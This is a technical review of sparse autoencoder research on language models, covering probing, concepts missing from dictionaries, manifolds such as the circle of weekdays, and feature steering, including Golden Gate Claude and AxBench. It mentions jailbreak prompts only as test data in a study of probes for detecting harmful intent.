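In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested more than 200 SAEs on eight measures, one of which was probing. The 35 probing tasks included recognising a person's profession from a biography, a document's language and a news story's topic. They averaged each feature's activation over the text and trained probes on the best one, two or five features.

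Every SAE did much better than a probe on the same number of coordinates of the raw activation, which scored 0.65 in the middle of Gemma-2-2B. This baseline is weak because there is no reason to expect a concept's direction to line up with one coordinate. Features also beat principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Their lead was substantially larger with five features than with one, as we would expect if some concepts need several features.

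Another of their measures tests more directly whether a small group of features holds a whole concept. Karvonen and colleagues trained a probe to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it learned to rely on gender as well as profession. They then set to zero the features that contributed most to a separate gender probe, and tested the professor–nurse probe on a balanced set of people. The score is

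(accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of a probe trained on profession alone − accuracy before)

A score of 1 means that removing the features repaired the probe completely. If gender information remains in other features or in the reconstruction error, the probe can still use it and the score is lower.

For most SAE designs, removing 20 features worked less well in larger dictionaries than in smaller ones, though Matryoshka SAEs generally improved with size. Most designs still got worse with size when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of features removed from 5 to 500, so the decline probably isn't just because 20 features are a smaller share of a larger dictionary. They suspect feature splitting or absorption. A larger dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations more accurately while leaving less of a given concept in any small group of features.

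### Harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study that used all four kinds of probe to detect one concept, harmful intent in a user's prompt. Some prompts included jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to get around a model's safety training. Others included harmful text but asked for something harmless, such as the number of words in it.

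The researchers trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on two sets, one of which resembled the training data. The other had 3,850 prompts from different datasets, including kinds of jailbreaks and harmless requests that were not in the training data. They read activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

A linear probe on the raw activation had an AUC of 1.0 on the familiar kind of prompt and 0.999 on the new kind. The best single feature could not fit even the training data. Probes on five or more features closed most of the gap, and probes on about 20 could fit the training data. But these probes did distinctly worse than the raw probe on the new prompts.

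The probe on the full reconstruction scored only 0.002 below the raw probe on familiar prompts, but 0.048 below it on new ones. The reconstruction therefore keeps nearly everything needed for familiar prompts, and the one-feature probe fails there mostly because it lacks information held in other features. On new prompts, some of the useful information seems to be in the reconstruction error, though the probe on the reconstruction may instead have learned different cues that don't transfer as well.

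Smith and colleagues suspected that their SAEs had been trained on too few real conversations, so they trained them further on chat data. This closed about half the gap between SAE probes and the raw probe and clearly improved the best single feature. But the reconstruction's shortfall on new prompts fell only from 0.048 to 0.039. The extra training seems to have done more to concentrate the concept in fewer features than to recover lost information.

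The team offered several explanations for the remaining gap. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts that the model uses. If it is, the SAE may have learned those concepts badly or missed some of them. Features for misleading patterns may also be as clear as features for the real ones, in which case limiting a probe to a few features would not favor the real ones. The team suspected a mixture of these explanations. Partly because of this study, it gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

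Features did help the researchers find a flaw in the data. A feature that responded to question marks was one of the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless prompts included questions. The researchers removed this clue and others like it before the final comparison, which probably helped the raw probe generalise too.

### Answerability, where both kinds of probe struggle

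Raw probes don't always transfer this well. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied whether a chat version of Gemma 2 represents that it can answer a question. They chose features and trained probes on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of passages with questions they may or may not answer, then tested both on other kinds of unanswerable question, such as an equation with an unknown variable or a request for the age of an invented celebrity.

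On SQuAD, the best features were about 80% accurate and the linear probe about 90%. Results on other datasets varied by task. In layer 31, several features and the probe did well on equations. A few features matched the probe on another set of passages with questions, but features did badly on yes-or-no questions. The probe did badly on celebrities, while some features did considerably better.

Adding features improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature elsewhere. The added features may have been specific to SQuAD's style of question. Heindrich and colleagues also found good layer 20 features for yes-or-no questions, equations and celebrities, but a search on SQuAD had not selected them. A poor result for the selected feature can therefore mean that the search missed a better one.

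The model also may not have a single concept of answerability. A missing variable and an unfamiliar name may activate different representations. If so, a single feature that covered both would match neither. The linear probe's failure on celebrities fits this explanation, because a single direction for answerability should have transferred to them.

### What the reconstruction error contains

If an SAE lacks a feature for a concept, the concept's contribution to the activation should remain in the reconstruction error. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for signs of this by testing how well they could predict the error e from the activation a. They fitted a matrix B on 150,000 activations to make Ba as close as possible to e, then tested it on another 97,000.

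A simple case shows why a missing feature would make the error predictable. Suppose a concept has strength x and direction w, of length 1, and the SAE has no feature for it. The activation contains xw, and so does the error. If everything else in the activation is nearly perpendicular to w, the matrix B = wwᵀ recovers the missing part:

Ba = w(w · a) ≈ xw

The matrix explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, and often about half. The size of the error was even easier to predict, with a linear probe explaining 70% to 95% of the variance in its squared length.

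Predictable error could also come from reconstructions that are too short. If an SAE's reconstructions were always 10% too short, the error would be 0.1a, where a is the activation, and a matrix could predict it perfectly. The measured reconstructions were about 10% too short. If this explained the predictable error, the predicted error would have pointed in nearly the same direction as the activation, but the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.5.

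As SAEs grew, the linearly predictable part of their error shrank, as expected if new features were capturing what smaller SAEs had missed. The rest, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers of Gemma 2 when about the same number of features fired per token. In other layers, it fell somewhat as SAEs grew. Larger SAEs also tended to have high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. If the trend continues beyond the sizes they tested, some error will remain no matter how many features are added.

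Engels and colleagues then trained new SAEs on the linear and nonlinear parts of one SAE's error, which were about equal in size. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features scored about five percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. These differences are modest, but they fit the idea that nonlinear error contains fewer undiscovered features.

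The nonlinear part of the error still affects the model's predictions. Replacing an activation with its reconstruction made the model worse at predicting the next token, and adding back either part of the error improved its predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

A better method of choosing features from the same dictionary reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so the encoder's mistakes don't seem to be the main cause of the nonlinear part. Letting more features fire on each token reduced the nonlinear part, but in the first-letter experiments it also made features less specific.

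None of these figures measures how much of a particular concept is missing. An SAE can leave a third of the variance unexplained and still preserve almost everything a probe needs for one task. It can also lose a rare concept entirely with hardly any effect on the total unexplained variance.

### Concepts with no feature

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but in 2024 Templeton and colleagues could find features for only about 60% of them in their sparse autoencoder with 34 million features.

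Here the model's own answers are the evidence that it knows the concept, so that evidence doesn't depend on what a probe can extract. But the answers don't show exactly what the SAE missed. A model can name a borough without having a separate direction for it in the middle layer, where Templeton and colleagues took their activations. The SAE might also represent the borough through a combination of several features for places and names.

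Templeton and colleagues studied chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that a concept was more likely to have its own feature if it appeared often in the training data. This follows from the training objective, because a dedicated feature reduces the loss only on tokens where its concept occurs, so its average benefit is proportional to the concept's frequency. When the number of features is limited, training therefore favours common concepts.

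Templeton and colleagues estimated that a concept found once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion features that sometimes fire. About 65% of the features in their largest SAE were dead, meaning they never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens. This left roughly 12 million live features, so by the same rule the SAE would often lack a feature for concepts that occur less than once in 12 million tokens. The team thought that finding every feature this way would take much more computing power than training the language model.

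This is a problem for safety monitoring because some of the most important concepts may be rare in ordinary text. Smith and colleagues got better results with extra chat data, which suggests that choosing the training text can partly make up for this rarity.

### Does the model use what the probe reads?

Under the information criterion for completeness, a feature is incomplete whenever a probe can read more about the concept from the whole activation than from the feature. But the probe may be combining clues that the model never combines. Suppose an activation contains 101 independent clues to a concept, each right 60% of the time. A probe that takes a majority vote among them is right about 98% of the time, even if the model has no representation of the concept for an SAE feature to miss.

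A large gap between a raw probe and a feature can appear even when the model has no concept for the feature to capture. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues compared the trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, with a copy whose weights were still random and which had learned no concepts. A probe on the raw activation was 94% accurate on the trained model and 84% accurate on the random one. Random layers still pass on information about which words a text contains, and for many of these tasks those words are enough to work out the answer. SAEs trained on the random model did about as badly as individual coordinates of its activations, or worse.

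A probe can also score higher than a feature by learning mistakes in the labels. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that seemed to fire on bad grammar but often disagreed with the labels. They had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority disagreed with about 25% of the original labels. On held-out sentences with wrong labels, the single feature was more accurate than a probe on 128 features, which was much more accurate than the raw probe. The feature's AUC of 0.76 against the original labels therefore understates how well it tracks grammar.

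Two of the study's authors, Subhash and Josh, summarised it in a blog post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. A commenter there argued that even a perfect SAE might lose such comparisons, because the model may not represent the concept at the chosen layer, or at any layer, or the concept may be a combination of many simpler ones. In each case, a probe on the raw activation can still piece together an answer that a probe on a few features cannot. According to another comment, features might capture the model's own concepts rather than the ones people want, but this would make SAEs much less useful in practice.

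Testing a probe on new data helps separate these possibilities, because incidental clues often change between datasets. The raw probe for harmful intent kept an AUC of 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts and jailbreaks, so it is less likely to have relied on incidental clues in its training data. It could still have combined several real signs of harm that the model represents separately. The answerability probe transferred unevenly, so it gives weaker evidence that the model has a single concept of answerability for its features to miss.

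A more direct test is to change what the probe reads and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Chanin and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they ablated the "short" feature, and found that the model used information that the main "starts with S" feature had left out. For harmful intent, a similar test would remove the raw probe's direction from the activation and measure whether the model complies with more harmful requests.

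## Can one direction hold a concept that has internal structure?

Information about a concept can be spread over several features because the concept has more internal structure than one direction can hold. A feature's value can only rise and fall, which is enough for a concept that varies only in how strongly it is present. But days, colours and dates also have positions relative to one another, and a model may arrange them along a curve or a surface.

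### Why the days of the week need two coordinates

Suppose a model places the seven days evenly around a circle of radius 1, so that neighbouring days are 51.4 degrees apart. A single direction gives each day one coordinate, the cosine of the angle between the day and the direction. If the direction points at Monday, the coordinates are:

| Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
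| 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |

Suppose the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, and each day gets a number for how far it lies along a direction pointing at Monday. Tuesday and Sunday get the same number, as do Wednesday and Saturday, and Thursday and Friday. Turning the direction 10 degrees towards Tuesday breaks the ties but puts the days in the order Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday. Every direction has this problem, because a point that travels once around the circle passes each intermediate value twice, once on the way up and once on the way down. Adding a second coordinate at right angles to the first gives each day its own place and keeps the days in order.

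One direction can still pick out one day. A feature that points at Wednesday has a value of 1 on Wednesday and 0.62 on Tuesday and Thursday before thresholding, so with a threshold of 0.7 it fires only on Wednesday. Its output is then zero on the other six days, so it doesn't distinguish between them. Manually increasing the feature's value moves the activation outwards past Wednesday, not around the circle towards Thursday.

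Some concepts that take two numbers to describe can be split into two one-dimensional features. If places vary independently in latitude and longitude, for example, one feature can represent each coordinate. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) therefore calls a representation irreducible only if no choice of axes splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. On the circle, a first coordinate of 0.62 leaves only two possible values for the second, so the coordinates are not independent.

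### Does the model use the circle?

Engels and colleagues used SAEs to look for such shapes. They grouped features whose decoder directions were similar, rebuilt activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results. In GPT-2, a small early language model, three of the 1,000 groups showed days of the week, months of the year, and years of the twentieth century arranged in order around circles. In Mistral 7B, they found circles for days and months.

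To test whether models use these circles, they gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". At the word "Monday", they moved the activation to another day's point in the circle's plane and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The plane therefore carried nearly all the information about the day that the model needed for the task.

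They then placed the activation at many points in the plane, both on and off the circle. Mistral's answer depended on the point's angle, which can only be calculated from both coordinates. A plane taken from the group of SAE features worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to the activations. At layer 8, the SAE plane put the new answer's score 2.01 ahead of the original's on average, compared with 2.58 for the fitted plane.

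A model that represents months in a circle may still do arithmetic on them without using the circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The circle of months was present at the word "August", but the model combined the inputs at a later token by ordinary addition, 6 + 8 = 14, rather than by using the circle, and then converted 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the internal sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February".

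### Two ways to capture a manifold

Days are an example of a concept manifold, a smooth shape whose points stand for different values of a concept. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found others in Llama-3.1-8B, including a helix for years and a curved surface for colours. They treat an activation as a sum of points, one from each of the few manifolds present in the text, and ask when an SAE recovers a manifold.

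Let k be the number of dimensions of the smallest flat space that contains the manifold. This is 2 for a circle and 3 for a helix, even though a single number fixes the position along either. By their definition, an SAE captures a manifold to within an error ε if there is one fixed set S of at most k features such that, for every point m on the manifold,

‖m − Σ zᵢdᵢ‖ ≤ ε, with the sum over the features in S

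In the global way of holding a manifold, the same small group of k features is used everywhere, and their values change as the point moves. Bhalla and colleagues prove that this works under three conditions. The decoder directions of the k features must span exactly the flat space that contains the manifold. The SAE's reconstruction error must be low. The cosine similarity between any two decoder directions in the dictionary must be below 1/(2k − 1), which is 1/3 for a circle and 1/5 for a helix.

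The proof assumes an ideal procedure for choosing which features to use, so a trained encoder could fail even when all three conditions hold. The limit on similarity is also strict. A dictionary with one feature pointing at each day breaks it, because neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62.

The local way is to cover the manifold with many features, each responsible for one patch. Bhalla and colleagues call this tiling and distinguish a clean form from a redundant one:

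| Arrangement | Number of features | How the features fire |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | about k | all together, everywhere on the manifold |
| Shattering | many more than k | one or a few per patch, rarely together |
| Dilution | many more than k | in overlapping groups that shift along the manifold |

An SAE can tile a manifold once it has more than k features to spend on it, and the sparsity penalty rewards it for doing so. Take N features spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, and rebuild each point exactly from its two nearest features. The average penalty is

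λ · tan(π/N) / (π/N)

This gives a penalty of 1.27λ for 4 features, 1.05λ for 8 and 1.01λ for 24. The reconstruction is perfect in every case, so the extra features only lower the penalty. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs of these three sizes on a circle and saw the same pattern. In the larger SAEs, each feature covered a narrower part of the circle, and the loss was slightly lower.

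A limit on how many features may fire has a similar effect. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* proves that if a concept varies freely in d dimensions but only k < d features may fire for it, the number of features needed grows at least in proportion to (1/ε)^((d−k)/k) as the permitted error ε shrinks. With one feature at a time, halving the error takes about twice as many features in two dimensions and four times as many in three. If d features may fire together, the concept needs only d features.

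Tiling could also explain why some concepts have no feature. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues, an SAE with 100 million features used so many of them to tile one common manifold that it represented only about 3 million distinct concepts. But when they let points vary in distance from the centre as well as in angle, the SAEs they trained stopped tiling and gained little from extra features. Points on GPT-2's circle of days also vary in distance from the centre, so real SAEs may avoid this extreme case, though Michaud and colleagues leave that open.

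### What trained SAEs do

Bhalla and colleagues first trained SAEs on artificial data built from 48 known manifolds. The SAEs captured the manifolds best with an intermediate number of active features. With fewer, they split manifolds among unrelated features, and with more, they represented each manifold redundantly.

They then trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. For each manifold, they picked the most useful features one at a time and measured how much of the manifold's variance these could reconstruct. This share kept rising well past k features before it levelled off, so no small group of features captured the manifold. They conclude that current SAEs are mostly in the diluted state.

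Individual features responded to parts of a manifold, though not always to a single patch. On the days manifold, different features responded most strongly near different days. On the years manifold, some features tracked the decade, while others tracked the last digit, firing once every ten years. Someone who read only the top examples of a last-digit feature could easily miss that it helps to encode a date.

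If a concept is the whole manifold, a feature that covers one patch can capture only part of it. The "Wednesday" feature can fire on every mention of Wednesday and still fail as a feature for the day of the week, and adjusting its threshold would not fix that. Only a group of features could capture the whole concept. This may also explain why adding features to a probe improves it gradually, since each new feature could cover another patch.

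Bhalla and colleagues' comparison of different SAEs supports this. Decoder directions matched poorly across the SAEs, but the feature values on a given manifold, taken together, matched well, so the SAEs had divided the same shape in different ways.

### Is a patch a fragment or a concept of its own?

One can also read these results as a success for single features. "Wednesday" is a concept in its own right, and a feature that detects it captures everything its label describes. On this view, "day of the week" is a family of seven concepts, and the circle only shows which ones are alike.

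If the patches are concepts in their own right, ordinary text should produce many activations near their centres and few in between. Moving an activation within a patch should change the model's behaviour little, while moving it across an edge should change the behaviour sharply. Separately trained SAEs should also put the edges in the same places. If the patches are instead slices of something continuous, ordinary text should also produce activations between the centres, with intermediate meanings, and the edges should be arbitrary.

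The best evidence suggests that the weekdays are separate concepts. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, drew a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days in Llama-3.1-8B. They moved a layer 2 activation along this curve at constant speed and observed the effect in layer 28. The layer 28 activation and the model's output changed in seven steps, slowly near each day and quickly between days. The stable regions also extended inwards and outwards from each day, like the spokes of a wheel.

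Gupta and colleagues then looked for what might occupy the gaps between days. Time of day was a natural candidate, because Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" shifts the activation towards Tuesday. Stated clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it by about as much. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equal push in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

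Sentences that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", didn't fill the gaps between days either. They moved the activation inwards along one day's spoke instead of around towards the other day. In excerpts from web pages, the activations for each day were widely scattered, mostly because the surrounding text shifted all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shift, seven separate clusters remained.

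The steps are weaker evidence than the empty gaps. Part of the pattern came from the model's scores for the day names themselves, and researchers don't yet know how reliably a stable region marks a real state of the model. Weekdays were also the most likely case for separate concepts, since people have only seven names for them.

Orientation is a better test of the continuous reading, because a curve in an image can point at any angle. In the image model InceptionV1, individual neurons and SAE features each respond to a narrow range of angles. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE variant whose units are small groups of directions. A single group stayed active at every angle and traced a closed loop as the curve turned. A curve at 40 degrees is the same concept as one at 45, so a single SAE feature seems to capture only part of the concept here.

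Whether language models represent colour, temperature and age continuously remains unsettled. Bhalla and colleagues moved activations between the average points for different values and saw the model's word choices change smoothly, as the continuous reading predicts. But they did this at layer 19, and Gupta and colleagues found that, for weekdays, changes close to the output look smooth even when the same movement in an early layer produces steps. Repeating the early-layer test on colours would help to distinguish the two readings, but Gupta and colleagues leave that for future work.

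Even if each day of the week is a separate concept, some tasks require the features for the whole group. The Wednesday feature is enough to monitor for mentions of Wednesday, but identifying which day the model is representing, or changing it from Wednesday to Thursday, also requires the features for the other days.

### Finding the groups

Engels and colleagues found the circles in GPT-2 by grouping features with similar decoder directions, but this method revealed few other shapes they could interpret. It can also fail in principle, because the features that capture a manifold globally may be at right angles to each other.

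Bhalla and colleagues group features by when they fire. They use the Ising model, borrowed from physics, which assigns each pair of features a coupling Jᵢⱼ. With sᵢ = 1 when feature i fires and −1 when it doesn't, the probability of a firing pattern is proportional to

exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The terms hᵢ account for how often each feature fires overall. A positive coupling then means that two features fire together more often than the rest of the pattern would predict, as in capture, and a negative coupling means that they fire together less often than it would predict, as in shattering. Either sign can indicate that two features belong to the same manifold.

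In a small test with three features each for colours, days and temperature, these couplings clearly separated the three groups. A simpler measure, the probability that one feature fires given that another does, also separated them, but similarity of decoder directions did not. Without labels, the couplings recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and revealed a new one for imprecision in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues still call the method a workaround, because many features respond to several things at once, which makes the groups less distinct.

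The alternative is to build groups into the SAE before training. Each group has several decoder directions, and the sparsity limit counts active groups instead of active directions, so a group counts once however many of its directions are active. The size of a group's output shows how strongly the concept is present, and the mixture of directions shows which value it has. On artificial manifolds, Fel and colleagues found that a single group recovered 93–97% of the variance of its manifold, compared with about 53% for a unit of an ordinary SAE. In the image model DINOv3, groups that could use up to 16 dimensions used about three on average.

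*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* tests the idea on language models. For each of ten families of concepts in GPT-2, such as weekdays, months and colours, the researchers selected the group of six directions that best detected the family and, for comparison, up to six ordinary SAE features chosen the same way. They then trained classifiers on each selection to identify the member, such as which month a text mentioned. Accuracy was 86.2% with the group and 68.9% with the best ordinary SAE. The comparison penalises tiling, because six features that each cover one month could not distinguish all twelve.

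The groups also affected behaviour. In Mistral 7B, on prompts where a month name was likely to come next, removing the part of the activation within the month group's directions lowered the probability of a month name from 86.1% to 40.9%. Removing the weekday group's part lowered the probability of a day name from 90.0% to 45.2%. About half the original probability remained in both cases, so even these groups don't contain everything that leads the model to name a month or a day. The GPT-2 version reconstructed activations slightly less well than ordinary SAEs, and short descriptions were less accurate at predicting when its groups fired (83.2%, against 86.3–88.4%).

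A concept can also be split between groups. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested the design from Fel and colleagues on another set of artificial shapes. The best-matching group recovered 77% of a shape's variance on average, while grouping an ordinary SAE's features after training recovered at most 65%. When certain shapes tended to occur together, the figure for grouping after training fell to 59%, while the figure for Fel and colleagues' design did not change. Some shapes were still divided between two groups, usually at nearly right angles to each other. Changing the number of groups or allowing more of them to fire did not prevent this.

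A new rule that makes overlapping groups compete raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained groups on real image models without this rule. Most of the concepts they examined were spread over several groups, and they had to ablate quite a few groups at once to see an effect.

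## Does clamping or removing one feature add or remove the whole concept?

If a concept is spread over several features, changing one of them should change only part of what the model does with the concept. Researchers can test this by turning a feature up or off. A feature is sufficient if turning it up makes the model act as though the concept, and whatever the model associates with that concept, were present. It is necessary if turning it off leaves the model unable to use the concept.

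### Golden Gate Claude

For 24 hours in May 2024, anyone could talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) gives examples of its typical answers. When asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

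Mentions of the toll and the fog are better evidence of sufficiency than mentions of the bridge's name, because they show that clamping one feature also activated some of the concept's associations. The feature may act more like a name, which later layers use to look up these facts as they would if the text had mentioned the bridge. In that case, removing the feature would not remove the facts, because they are stored elsewhere in the model.

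Templeton and colleagues got similar results with more abstract features. When they clamped an addition feature to five times its maximum, the model gave 3 as the output of a function that multiplied 1 by 2, and described the function as adding its inputs. When they clamped a code-error feature to three times its maximum, the model produced an error message for correct code. When they clamped the same feature to minus five times its maximum on faulty code, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the bug. The error message described only one kind of error, inputs of a type that can't be added, and the researchers suspected that many other features represent other kinds.

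These were single examples without scores. The public demo didn't measure how often the model still answered the question, what general ability it lost, or whether an instruction to keep mentioning the bridge would have worked as well. Even so, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, which criticises the feature's name, accepts that the feature corresponds to the bridge at very high values.

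### Effects on other subjects

Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reported the first systematic test. The researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with each of 29 features related to social bias and political views, at strengths from −20 to 20. For all 29, the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. If these strengths are multiples of each feature's maximum, as in the earlier work, then the setting at which the model called itself the bridge was well outside this range.

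Within the range, some features had roughly the effects their names suggest. Raising an anti-abortion feature from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%. Raising a feature for considering multiple perspectives from 0 to 5 lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%.

Other effects were harder to predict. A feature that fires on discussions of gender bias raised the gender-bias score by 10% and the age-bias score by 13%. The anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while an immigration feature changed them by only 3.9%.

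These side effects may occur because the features' directions contain more than their names suggest, or because the model links the subjects. People who oppose abortion are more likely to favour restricting immigration, so a complete representation of the anti-abortion stance might shift answers on both. Anthropic found in preliminary experiments that steering with written prompts had comparable side effects, which supports the second explanation. An effect on another subject is therefore only weak evidence that a feature is faulty.

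The immigration feature's small effect is a clearer failure of sufficiency, at least if the concept is an opinion about immigration. If the feature represents immigration as a topic, we shouldn't expect it to shift answers in one direction. The researchers named the features from the texts that activate them, which show what a feature is about but not the direction in which it will shift the model's answers. They also estimated each answer's probability from only ten samples, so small changes are uncertain.

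### Features that detect and features that write

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which mainly detect patterns in the text, from output features, which mainly influence the words the model produces. A feature can be strong in one role and weak in the other because its encoder and decoder directions can differ.

For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its decoder direction would promote most if it fed straight into the model's final step. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they amplified the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and looked at the highest-ranked token from the list. With rank r, probability p and a vocabulary of V tokens, they calculated

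P = (1 − r/V) · p

The output score is the value of P with the feature amplified minus its value without.

In a sample of 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Few features scored high on both.

For example, one feature in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Turning it up moderately didn't steer the model towards its concept, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Turning it up produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

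Even features with high scores for both jobs often made the model write words associated with their concept instead of the concept itself. A "contact" feature produced "lenses", and a "mission" feature produced "statement". This suggests that amplifying a feature that detects a word can make the model act as though the word had just appeared, so it predicts what usually comes next.

The scores capture only a feature's most direct effects on words. Features in the middle layers tended to score low on both measures, but the Golden Gate Bridge feature came from the middle of its model and steered it strongly. A feature with a low output score may therefore still affect behaviour.

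Two features can also have nearly identical descriptions but different effects. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026) describes two features that both fire on the word "green" and promote green-related tokens. They come from a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to an SAE, but its features read from one layer and can write to several. When the model was asked for the colour of grass, inhibiting one feature changed its answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other left the answer unchanged.

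The second feature was connected to later features for hex codes, which specify colours on web pages. When the researchers asked the model for the hex value of green, inhibiting this feature changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue. Both features are about green, but they affect different uses of it.

They then built ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, in which only one feature in each group changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the features by how likely they were to be the one that worked. The measure was

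(rank given to the correct feature − 1) / (number of features − 1)

so 0 is perfect and random ranking averages 0.5. With only each feature's top activating examples, the model scored 0.457, hardly better than chance. Adding the tokens that the feature promotes brought this to 0.446. Adding its strongest connections to later features as well brought it to 0.355. The researchers chose the groups to be difficult, and they describe the work as preliminary. For hard cases like these, though, reading top examples reveals very little about which feature will steer the model.

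In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in a broader comparison. They trained 90 SAEs on three models and measured how well descriptions of the features predicted when they fired, and how well the features steered. The rankings of the SAEs on these two measures had a Kendall correlation of 0.298. If there are no ties, this means the SAE with the better descriptions also steered better in about 65% of pairs. When they kept only the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next word, the correlation disappeared.

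### AxBench and its reply

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared SAE features with simpler ways of steering. They took 500 concepts for each model layer they tested from existing labels of SAE features. For each concept, Gemma 2 models had to follow ordinary instructions while working the concept into their answers. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

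3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer graded 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and an answer with any grade of zero scores 0. A feature therefore can't score well by making the model repeat "bridge" endlessly.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well most of the methods could detect the concepts in text. These are some of the averages:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
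| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen for detecting the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Choosing SAE features that were better detectors raised the SAE's detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered its steering score. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered even worse than the SAE features. A direction that detects a concept well can therefore be poor at steering the model to produce it.

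Wu and colleagues caution that the poor results were partly due to inaccurate labels, because automatic labelling tends to name individual words and miss more abstract concepts. A feature with the wrong label can produce its true concept perfectly and still score zero.

Arad and colleagues repeated the steering test on Gemma-2-9B and kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1. This filtering raised the average steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. The filtered scores are about three times the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues had reported, but part of that gap was there before filtering. Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an inconsistent grader could explain their higher starting scores. Filtering also drops the concepts whose features steer badly, while the published scores for other methods cover all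 the concepts.

Jørgensen and Hansen (May 2026) replied to AxBench in *Steering LLMs?* with a different way of labelling features. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature and tag, they measured how well the share of a post's tokens on which the feature fired predicted whether the post had that tag. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs for each site.

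Jørgensen and Hansen also changed the steering method. They clamped the feature, whereas Wu and colleagues had added a multiple of its direction, and they used 20 instructions per feature instead of 10. They present choosing a separate strength for each feature as an improvement, although Wu and colleagues describe doing this for each concept as well.

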